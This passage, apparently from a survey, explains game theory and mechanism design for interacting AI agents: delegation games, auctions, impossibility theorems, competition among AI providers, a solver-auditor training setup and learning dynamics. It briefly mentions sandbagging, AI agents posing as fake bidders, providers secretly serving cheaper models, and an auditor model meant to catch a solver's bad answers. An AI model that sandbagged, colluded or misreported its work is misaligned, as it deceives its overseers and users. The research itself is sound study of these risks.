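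Language is also ambiguous. Su and colleagues note that an instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. Clearer wording would not help two purchasing agents whose instructions set them against each other. If each firm told its agent to consider the rival's interests, the agent would again need to know how much weight to give them, and neither firm could easily check the other's instructions.

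### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, provide a way to separate an agent's failure to serve its principal from the agents' failure to work well together. A delegation game has two payoff tables for the same set of actions, one for the agents and one for their principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The model has four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

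| | Preferences | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control of an agent by its principal** | Individual alignment: 1 if agent and principal have the same preferences, 0 if they have opposite ones | Individual capability: how close the agent comes to its best possible response to the others |
| **Cooperation between agents** | Collective alignment: 1 if all the agents have the same preferences | Collective capability: how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest welfare |

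Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten does not change its preferences, so Sourbut and colleagues put payoffs on a common scale before comparing them. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Both cars prefer the motorway, especially if the other car stays off it. The first car's individual alignment, or how closely its preferences match its passenger's, is only 1/3 because its passenger would rather take the beach road. The second car's is 5/6. The cars' collective alignment, or how closely their preferences match each other's, is 1/3 because each prefers to have the motorway to itself.

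Any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. Agents that are all perfectly faithful and capable can therefore still do well or badly together. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs depend on a small number x. In the chip buyers' case, a firm gets 1 if it pads while its rival is honest, and 0 if it is honest while its rival pads. If both are honest, each gets 1 − x/2, and if both pad, each gets x/2.

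If each agent has exactly its firm's preferences, the agents' game has the same equilibria as a game played by the firms themselves. If each agent also responds perfectly to the other, they must end up in an equilibrium, and mutual padding is the only one. With x = 0.02, each firm gets 0.01 when it could have had 0.99, an average loss of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the gap between a firm's best and worst payoffs. In general the loss is 1 − x, so it approaches the whole gap as x approaches 0. In the chip game used so far, the loss by the same measure is one third.

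The agents would avoid this loss if each cared even slightly about the other firm's payoff. With x = 0.02, padding raises a firm's payoff by 0.01 and lowers its rival's by 0.99, so honest ordering becomes dominant once each agent values the other firm's payoff at slightly more than 1% of its own firm's. The agents would no longer be perfectly aligned with their firms, but both firms would be far better off. However, a firm that made this change alone would get 0 instead of 0.01, so it would still need some assurance that its rival would do the same.

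Agents can also do badly when their preferences are almost identical. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value between $2 and $100. In the usual version, the airline pays both owners the lower claim, plus $2 for the owner who made it and minus $2 for the other. Both owners do better when both claims are high, but if both plan to claim $100, either can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. The same reasoning applies at each lower value until both claim $2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss at the only equilibrium approaches its maximum.

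If control and cooperation are both perfect, the principals reach an outcome on their Pareto frontier, but that outcome may not maximise their total welfare. An agent whose payoffs run from 0 to 100 counts for more in the agents' total than one whose payoffs run from 0 to 10, even if their principals have equal stakes. The agents could then help one principal less than they harm the other. Sourbut and colleagues show that the principals are guaranteed the highest total welfare if the agents' payoffs also give each principal the right relative weight. A developer setting a team reward also chooses these weights when deciding how much each firm's profit counts.

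Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games. When they fixed three of the measures at 0.9, the principals' average welfare rose as the fourth increased. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability. Because the payoffs were random, the experiment cannot show which measure is lowest among deployed AI agents, and finding out would be difficult. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, but capability was much harder because an observer sees only what the agents achieved, not what they could have achieved. The proposed estimates require watching the agents act both alone and together, and rival firms might not allow either.

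## Can rules be designed so that self-interested agents behave well?

Rival firms may never agree on what to reward their agents for, but the chip supplier can still change the rules for ordering.

Economists call such a set of rules, including any payments it requires, a mechanism. A participant's private information, such as how much a batch of chips is worth to its firm, is called its type. In a direct mechanism, each participant reports its type, truthfully or not. The designer has to choose the rules without knowing anyone's type.

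Charging agents for the harm they cause can discourage harmful behaviour. In the chip game, A's padding lowers B's payoff by 2 points whatever B does. If the supplier charged 2 points for padding, A would get 1 instead of 3 by padding against an honest rival, and −1 instead of 1 by padding against another padder. Ordering honestly would give A 2 and 0 in those cases, so it would become the dominant strategy. The supplier would have to know how many chips each firm needs, but an auction can impose the right charge without that knowledge.

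### The second-price auction

Suppose the supplier sells a single batch of chips worth 10 to one firm, 7 to another and 4 to a third. Each firm's agent submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

If all three bid their true values, the firm that values the batch at 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. It would still pay 7 if it bid 8 or 50, and if it bid below 7 it would not win the batch and would gain nothing. The firm that values the batch at 7 gains nothing by bidding honestly, but to win it would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10, a loss of 3. The firm that values it at 4 would lose 6 if it did the same.

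The same argument holds for any numbers, and whether or not the other firms bid honestly. An agent that wins pays the highest of the other firms' bids, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. It wants the batch exactly when its value is above that price, and bidding its true value makes it win in those cases and no others.

That price also equals the loss the winner causes the other firms, because without the winner the batch would have gone to a firm that values it at 7. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this rule to sales of several items by charging each participant the value that others lose because it took part.

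### Two standards of honesty

The second-price auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, which means an honest report is at least as good for a participant as any other report, whatever the other participants do. A weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best on average when the participant has correct beliefs about how likely each type is and the others are honest too.

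In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, agents bid less than their value, because an honest bid of the full value can never make a profit. Suppose there are two firms, and each believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b up to 5 wins with probability b/5. A firm with value v expects to gain (v − b) × b/5, which is highest when b is half of v. Bidding half is each firm's best response when the other does the same, so it is an equilibrium, in which a firm with a value of 8 bids 4.

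Now suppose the supplier asks for values instead of bids and charges the winner half of what it reported. The firm with a value of 8 does best by reporting 8, because the rule already reduces its bid as much as the firm would have. But this depends on what the firm believes about its rival's value. If its agent discovered that the rival's value was 2, it would report just over 2 and pay about 1 instead of 4. In a second-price auction, discovering this would give the agent no reason to change its bid.

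The halving trick works generally. For any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, we can build a new mechanism in which participants report their types and the mechanism carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium with the same outcomes. This argument proves the revelation principle for both standards of honesty. The principle does not guarantee that a good honest mechanism exists. Economists have even used it to prove that no mechanism can achieve certain goals, by showing that no honest mechanism can.

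### Two impossibility theorems

Honest bidding in these auctions depended largely on payments. Without payments, there are far fewer ways to guarantee honesty. In separate papers in 1973 and 1975, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on rules that pick one option from participants' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, participants may rank the options in any order, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, then one participant is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

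Suppose five firms' agents vote on a common data format, and ties go to the format that comes first in the alphabet. Two agents prefer X and two prefer Y. The fifth likes Z best, then Y, then X. If each agent votes for its favorite, X and Y tie and X wins. The fifth agent can vote for Y instead and get its second choice rather than its last. Another voting rule might remove this incentive to vote dishonestly, but it would create others unless it let one agent decide every outcome.

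If the premises are relaxed, some rules give agents no reason to lie. Majority vote is one, when there are only two options. Another is picking the middle report, when agents are choosing a number, such as a delivery date, and each prefers dates closer to its ideal. If three agents want days 3, 8 and 12, the rule picks day 8. The agent that wants day 12 changes nothing by asking for day 20, and if it asks for day 5, the rule picks day 5, which is further from its ideal.

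Payments have limits too. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can guarantee every worthwhile deal between one buyer and one seller, under these conditions:

- Each side privately knows its own value for the item, and the two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Neither side has to take part if it expects to lose.
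- No outsider puts in money.

The obstacle is that both the buyer and the seller need a reason to be honest. A designer could give them one by having the buyer pay the value the seller reports, while the seller receives the value the buyer reports. If the item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.8. Neither can improve its own price by lying, but someone else has to supply the 0.4 difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

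Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under the best feasible rule, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can reach this result by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so the offer reaches the asking price only if v − c is at least 1/4. For example, a buyer who values the item at 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2.

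If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs with no worthwhile deal as zero. With the quarter-point gap, the average gain is 9/64, about 84% as much. Only 56% of worthwhile deals take place, but the missed ones are the least valuable.

More haggling cannot recover the remaining gains from trade, because any haggling procedure is itself a mechanism and is subject to the same limit. More intelligent agents would also face this limit, as long as each kept its valuation private and used that private information to get a better price. The loss shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, because each has little influence on the price.

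### What a mechanism needs

A mechanism needs a designer with authority over the interaction. The supplier has this authority because the firms need its chips. Two agents that meet in negotiations may have nobody with authority over them. Contracts or mediators that agents choose for themselves raise different questions. A designer also has its own aims, so the supplier might prefer a rule that raises its revenue over one that gets the chips to the firm that needs them most.

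Outcomes must also be enforceable, which requires someone to check them. In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues study companies that sell access to language models. Such a company could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or pad its answers with meaningless text to raise the bill. Cao and colleagues treat this as a mechanism design problem because the buyer cannot directly observe the quality it paid for.

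Participants' preferences have to stay stable as well. The second-price auction gives an agent that values the chips at 10 no reason to misreport that value, but it doesn't prevent a rival from sending a message that persuades the agent to lower it to 6. The agent would then honestly bid 6 and lose the chips to the firm that values them at 7.

Collusion can defeat even a dominant-strategy mechanism, because the guarantee covers only agents acting alone. If the firms with values of 10 and 7 agree that the firm with a value of 7 won't bid, the price falls from 7 to 4. The winner saves 3, which it can share with its partner.

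AI agents add another problem, because one firm can easily run several copies that pose as separate bidders. In the single-batch auction, a firm gains nothing by entering twice, because its extra bid can only raise the price. With two batches, copies can be profitable. Suppose firm A values the pair at 10, firm B values it at 8, and neither has any use for a single batch. Under the VCG mechanism with honest bids, A wins both batches and pays 8. But B could pose as two unrelated bidders, each offering 9 for one batch, and their combined 18 would beat A's 10. Each copy would pay 1, because the other bidders' stated values would total 10 if it were absent and 9 with it present. B would get both batches for 2, although A values them more. Economists studied this "false-name" bidding before language models existed, but software agents make it easy, and a designer who wants to prevent it has to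 verify who is behind each bid.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper, extends the theory to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. It assumes that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. Suppose a firm pays a forecasting agent more for harder tasks. A weak agent cannot pose as a strong one, so the firm only needs to make sure that a strong agent never gains by posing as a weak one. The paper uses this asymmetry to derive a version of the revelation principle and applies it to sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately performs below its ability.

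A rule that works for each trade may still leave problems for the market as a whole. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) warn in *Agent Bazaar* that language-model agents can collectively make marketplaces more volatile.

### Incentive compatibility as a form of alignment

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose using mechanisms to align AI systems with the societies they operate in. They argue that training cannot anticipate every setting and that designers could leave an agent's goals as they are and change the rules around it. In their example, two agents each want as much cake as possible, while the person they serve wants an equal split. If one agent cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter gets the smaller piece of any uneven cut, so it does best by cutting evenly.

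The example relies on both agents wanting the same thing. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The chooser cares only about chocolate, and the cutter knows this and likes both flavors equally. The cutter can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the piece with more chocolate, leaving the cutter with nearly three quarters of the cake. Neither agent would object, but the person who wanted an equal split would not get it.

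Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest that software could search for rules to suit each new setting. They also discuss contracts, which tie an agent's pay to results, and persuasion, in which a person chooses what information the agent receives. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. Incentive compatibility, which they call a "free lunch" because of the revelation principle, is one only in comparison with other rules. The two impossibility theorems still apply to any rule the search could find.

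### Competition between AI providers

In these examples, somebody designs the rule. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether competition among several AI systems, each with the wrong goal, could produce good results for a user.

Collina and colleagues model a user who must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, as when a doctor chooses a treatment. Several AI providers have relevant information and their own preferences about what the user does. Each provider commits to a "conversation rule", much as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user then decides how to question the models and what to do. The providers' choices form a game, and the researchers study its Nash equilibria.

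Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. More exactly, there must be weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state:

| weighted average of the providers' utilities + c − user's utility | ≤ ε

A smaller error ε means a better match. The convex hull of the providers' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages. Nobody has to know the weights, and no single provider's utility has to be close to the user's.

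For example, two drug makers each offer a diagnostic model. Patients need either drug X or drug Y, and the doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right one and 0 otherwise. Each model also values the right prescription at 1, but adds 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its maker's own drug. For a patient who needs X, the payoffs are:

| Prescription | Doctor | Model from X's maker | Model from Y's maker | Average of the two models |
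|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug X** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Drug Y** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When a patient needs X, the model from Y's maker ranks the wrong drug higher. But the two models' biases cancel, so the average of their utilities is always exactly 1 above the doctor's, whether the patient needs X or Y. The condition is therefore met with no error.

With this cancellation, competition leads to good advice. Suppose neither model reveals anything and the doctor prescribes X to everyone, although half the patients need Y. The model from Y's maker then averages 0.5. It could raise its average to 2 by telling the doctor which drug each patient needs, so silence is not an equilibrium. In general, any provider could switch to the advice that a perfectly aligned model would give. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities would not rise either.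 Since that average matches the user's utility to within ε, the user gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned model would provide.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, she gets within 2ε of that model's value in every equilibrium.
- If the user reports her estimates honestly and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best, she still does nearly as well as possible. This version assumes that her information and the models' information largely overlap in value, so that having one makes the other less useful.
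- If the user tests all the models and then relies on the best one, she again gets within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her. This version needs no assumption about how information is distributed.

The guarantee for the less strategic user is loose. The proof requires trillions of rounds of conversation to bring the user's estimation error below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although real conversations might need far fewer. The version in which the user picks one model has weaker assumptions and is closer to how firms buy software.

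To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single model. For film ratings, where average human ratings represented the user, the reduction was 71 to 75%. An unweighted average did worse than the best single model on films, so the improvement there depended on the weights. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

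These results support the condition only in part. The experiments measured average error, whereas the theorems need a limit on the error for every action and state. The experiments also used the models' opinions as a stand-in for what providers want. Rewordings of one prompt are likely to err in different directions, but companies may share a bias. For example, if some patients need no drug, both drug makers still prefer a prescription, and no weighting removes that preference. Providers that all profit from keeping users in conversation would pose the same problem.

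Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one model, with five or six providers and a few states and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails. The theory also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user interprets their advice correctly, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is demanding.

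*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a market with many users and compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same model. With personalisation, each user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model that has the information all providers share. This result requires each provider's utility to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her.

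The guarantee can fail when everyone gets the same model. Suppose two users both want to learn a fact. One provider gains 1 if the first user learns it and 3 if the second does not, and the other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Because the users share a model, informing one means informing both, so each provider gets 1 if the users are informed and 3 if they are not. Neither user learns the fact, and neither provider has a reason to change.

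A stricter condition is that each provider's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities. This rules out the problem when providers can reveal everything they know. If doctors cared only about treatment, the drug makers would fail this condition because each also values its own sales. In survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the stricter condition fitted about 40% less well than the condition for personalised models.

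### A solver and an auditor

A developer that controls several agents can also use incentives to make one agent check another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty. In the paper, a "solver" model answers questions and an "auditor" model decides whether to challenge the answers. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the models need not reason about rewards.

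The auditor needs incentives too. If the solver is always reliable, auditing costs effort and catches nothing, so training weakens it. The solver can then get away with bad answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for ordinary rewards, the only equilibrium is one in which both models mix their behaviour:

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

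share of answers audited = temptation to cheat / (reward for passing − reward when caught)

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for a catch, loses 0.25 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 for a false alarm. The solver gets 1 for passing and −1 when caught, and cheating gains it an extra 0.5 whether or not it is caught. In equilibrium, half the answers are good and the auditor checks a quarter of them. If the developer changes the solver's −1 to −3, the auditor checks only an eighth of the answers, and still only half are good. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 2 would increase the share of good answers to 70%.

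Models that learn gradually may not reach even this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, one copy of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, wrote programs or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that exposed a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced good results on separate problems. It scored a correct program highest and an undetected error far below a refusal.

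"Hallucination" here means the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On held-out problems, this share fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, which was 52% lower than the best alternative. It stayed near 60% when training used fixed rewards or no auditor. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

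On LiveCodeBench, the solver was more often right when it answered, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the model with the fixed reward. By the experimenters' own measure of value, it also did worse than the original, untrained model. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

This approach suits programming because running a program against tests settles who was right. No such test exists for whether a purchasing agent negotiated in good faith. The developer also controlled the training of both models, and the experiment did not test collusion between a solver and an auditor. Rival firms could submit their agents to a common auditor, but they would first have to agree on who runs it and what it may inspect.

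## Do learning agents reach an equilibrium, and is it a good one?

Economists who compare ordering rules by their equilibria assume that the buyers' agents will reach those equilibria. But agents that learn from experience start with some other behaviour and adjust it while their rivals adjust too. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, point out that this is difficult even when the game stays the same and every agent can see exactly what each of its actions would have earned.

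### Learning in circles

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent A wins a penny from agent B if the coins match, and B wins one from A if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If A favoured heads, B could profit by showing tails.

Suppose A starts at 50% heads and B at 60%. After each round, both agents shift towards the side that would have paid better, by as many percentage points as the other agent was away from 50%:

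| Round | A's chance of heads | B's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |

Because B favours heads at first, A moves towards heads. Heads is then a bad choice for B, which cuts back to playing it 50% of the time by round 3. But A is playing heads 70% of the time by then, so B starts to favour tails, and A has to shift back towards tails too. Each agent responds correctly to what the other has just done, but by then the other has changed its strategy.

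Let x and y be how far A's and B's chances of heads are above 50%. After a round they become x + sy and y − sx, where s is the size of the adjustment (1 in the table). The squares of the new values add up to (1 + s²)(x² + y²), so each round takes the agents further from the equilibrium. Smaller adjustments only slow this down. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) study the same equations in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* and prove that the agents still make no progress towards the equilibrium if they share their gains and losses in any way that keeps the total unchanged.

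### What no learning rule can guarantee

Several better learning rules provably converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Researchers have looked for a rule that would work in every game. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if the agents can randomise, but his proof gives no practical way to find one.

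Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium can be extremely hard. They compared it to a problem called "end of the line", in which a traveller stands at the start of a road in a finite network with too many junctions to list. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, so the traveller's road must end somewhere, but following it could take an astronomical number of steps, and nobody knows a reliable shortcut. They proved that finding an equilibrium, even approximately, is as hard as this problem and every other problem in a class called PPAD. Their proof covered games with three or more agents, and other researchers soon extended it to two.

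Decades of searching have not produced a fast algorithm for PPAD problems, but nobody has proved that none exists. The result also concerns the hardest games, and some games are much easier. Zero-sum games are easy to solve, and anyone can find the chip game's equilibrium by inspecting four cells. But if agents could quickly learn an equilibrium in every game, a computer could simulate them and solve every PPAD problem quickly.

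A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Most purchasing agents fit this description, since they know their own firm's margins but not a rival's. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that responds only to current strategies is sure to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

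One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three agents in a circle, each choosing between two actions and wanting to differ from the next agent. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A slight change to agent 3's payoffs can move agent 1's part of the equilibrium to, say, 51%, while the others stay at 50%. A learning rule that converges to equilibrium must then keep agent 1 at 51%. But agent 1's own payoffs have not changed and it cannot see agent 3's, so it must also stay at 51% in the original game, where that is an error. The same applies to the other two agents. None of them corrects its own small errors, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some disturbances then grow.

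This result does not apply to some kinds of game, such as zero-sum games, where an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Randomness also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that agents following a simple rule reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all games that have one, if the number of agents is large compared with the number of actions.

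Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, found a game with two agents and three actions each in which no deterministic rule can always converge to an equilibrium, even if it takes everyone's payoffs into account. The result assumes that agents that reach an equilibrium stay there, and that some measure of progress falls steadily until they reach one, ending at the same value for all connected equilibria. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that met these conditions would smoothly shrink the whole space of strategies onto that loop, which is impossible for the same reason that a drumskin can't shrink onto its rim without tearing.

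The loop exists because of exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change would break. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But somebody must first find that equilibrium, which is the PPAD problem again. They also extended the impossibility to approximate equilibria in a family of games that survives small changes to the payoffs, though this requires agents to stay put at every approximate equilibrium as well.

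Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that if a learning rule always converged and each of its steps were quick to compute, every PPAD problem would have a fast solution. The earlier hardness result does not imply this, because the rule might need an enormous number of steps. They prove a narrower result, that if such a rule also came with an easily computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal a smaller class of problems. Most experts believe the two classes are different. The full conjecture remains open, and they give reasons to expect that the usual methods of proof will not settle it.

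### Learning without regret

Agents can meet a less demanding standard in every game. An agent's regret is the payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action in every past round, with the others' play unchanged, minus what it actually earned. Suppose B shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies and A breaks even. Always showing heads would have won A 60 pennies and lost it 40, so A's regret is 20. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives more weight to actions that have done well, achieves this whatever the other agents do.

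In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they are using at a given time may not. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis et al., 2022) lists research in which the averages converge while the agents' actual play cycles, moves away from equilibrium or becomes chaotic.

In games that are not zero-sum, even the averages may not approach a Nash equilibrium. No-regret learners instead approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is defined using an imaginary mediator. The mediator picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its part. Before hearing its part, each agent can agree to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would gain by committing to a fixed action.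 A correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent would gain by disobeying after hearing its part.

Learning agents need no mediator, because the record of their past play supplies the probabilities. An agent with low regret could not have gained much by playing one fixed action throughout. If every agent has low regret, the record is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. According to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025), the error is at most the largest regret of any agent divided by the number of rounds.

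*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives each player a payoff of −6. Suppose that in each round one player, chosen at random, plays scissors and the other plays paper. Each player averages 0. A player who always played rock instead would also average 0, and one who always played paper or scissors would do worse because of the ties. Neither player can gain by committing to a single move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other will play scissors and would do better by playing rock.

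Choosing evenly among the six combinations without a tie is a correlated equilibrium in which each player averages 0, and the paper describes learners whose record of play approaches it. In the Nash equilibrium where both players choose independently at random, a third of rounds are ties and each player averages −2. Learners can therefore do better than a Nash equilibrium because their shared history correlates their actions.

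Recent work has made this convergence much faster. With Hedge, reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) gave a method whose error after T rounds is roughly proportional to (log T)/T. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) obtained the same rate for Markov games, where the situation can change, improving on the previous best of (log⁵ T)/T.

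Soleymani and Piliouras found a learning rule for which the limit on total regret no longer grows with the number of rounds. Each agent predicts that an action's payoff will be close to what it was in the last round. This works because the rule makes every agent change its behavior gradually, which makes it predictable to the others. For n agents with at most d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, no agent's total regret exceeds 96√n(2 + log d). With two agents and two actions, the limit is about 366 points, so average regret falls below 0.01 within about 37,000 rounds. Reducing the limit on average regret tenfold now takes only ten times as many rounds.

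This guarantee assumes that every agent uses the same rule and sees what each of its actions would have earned on average. A purchasing agent sees only the result of the order it placed, and its rival probably runs different software. An added safeguard protects an agent against arbitrary opponents, but the agent's regret may then grow with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does with Hedge.

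Other researchers want the agents' current strategies to converge as well as their average strategies, a property called last-iterate convergence. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a method for achieving this in a class of two-player zero-sum problems where each agent observes only the payoff it receives. The error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) contrasts last-iterate convergence with output convergence, in which an algorithm only has to report a good strategy and may play something else while it learns.

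Which of these results matters depends on what the learning is for, a question Shoham and colleagues raised about multi-agent learning. A programmer who wants to solve a card game can let two copies of a learning agent play each other and keep the average strategy. A firm whose agent learns while buying chips cares about what it earns while learning, which regret measures. A supplier trying to predict next week's orders needs the current strategies to settle. Convergence to equilibrium is most useful to the supplier, but the guarantees are weakest in that case. Stone's objection about the limits of game theory applies to all these results.

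### Converging on a bad outcome

In the chip game, convergence means that both agents pad their orders. Padding always earns one point more than ordering honestly, so an agent's regret is the number of rounds in which it ordered honestly. After 1,000 rounds of mutual honesty, each agent would have 2,000 points and a regret of 1,000. No-regret learners must therefore pad in almost every round, and would earn only about 1,000 points each. The regret calculation ignores retaliation, because it assumes that a rival would have kept ordering honestly while the agent padded.

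The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members act independently. For costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For payoffs, it is the highest possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. In the chip game it is 4/2, or 2.

Braess's paradox shows that giving agents more options can create this loss where there was none. In the version Kwon and colleagues use, four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, two drivers take each route, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would be the third car on the other narrow road and take 30 + 45 = 75 minutes.

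Now the city opens a new road from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver who goes from S to A can cross to B and finish on the second narrow road. That road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all four cars on it, while the road from A to E takes 45. A driver who used to go from S to B also saves at least 5 minutes by going through A. Every driver therefore uses both narrow roads, whatever the others do, and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

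No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes. If all four ignored the new road, their average would return to 65 minutes, the lowest possible. The new road has raised the price of anarchy from 1 to 80/65, or about 1.23. Perfect navigation software in every car would not help, since each car is already taking its fastest route. Kwon and colleagues mention a possible case in London, where the local council expected closing the Strand to cars to improve traffic flow.

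Some equilibria that learners can reach are better than these examples suggest. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise, and define a form of stability that applies to many learning rules. If a mixed equilibrium is stable in this sense throughout its neighbourhood, agents that start nearby can learn it and, "up to strategic equivalence", no nearby change of strategies would make all of them better off.

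That qualification means that So and Ma disregard any part of an agent's payoff that the agent's own choice cannot affect. In the chip game, this removes the two points each firm loses when its rival pads, and that loss is the only reason mutual padding is bad. Mutual padding would then pass their test of collective rationality. Their theorem does not cover mutual padding, because it is not a mixed equilibrium, but a mixed equilibrium could pass the test while agents harmed one another in the same way.

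### Which equilibrium do learners reach?

When a game has several equilibria, learning agents also have to settle on one. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or drive on. In Daskalakis and colleagues' version, each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −5 and the other gets 1. The game has two pure equilibria, and each favours a different driver.

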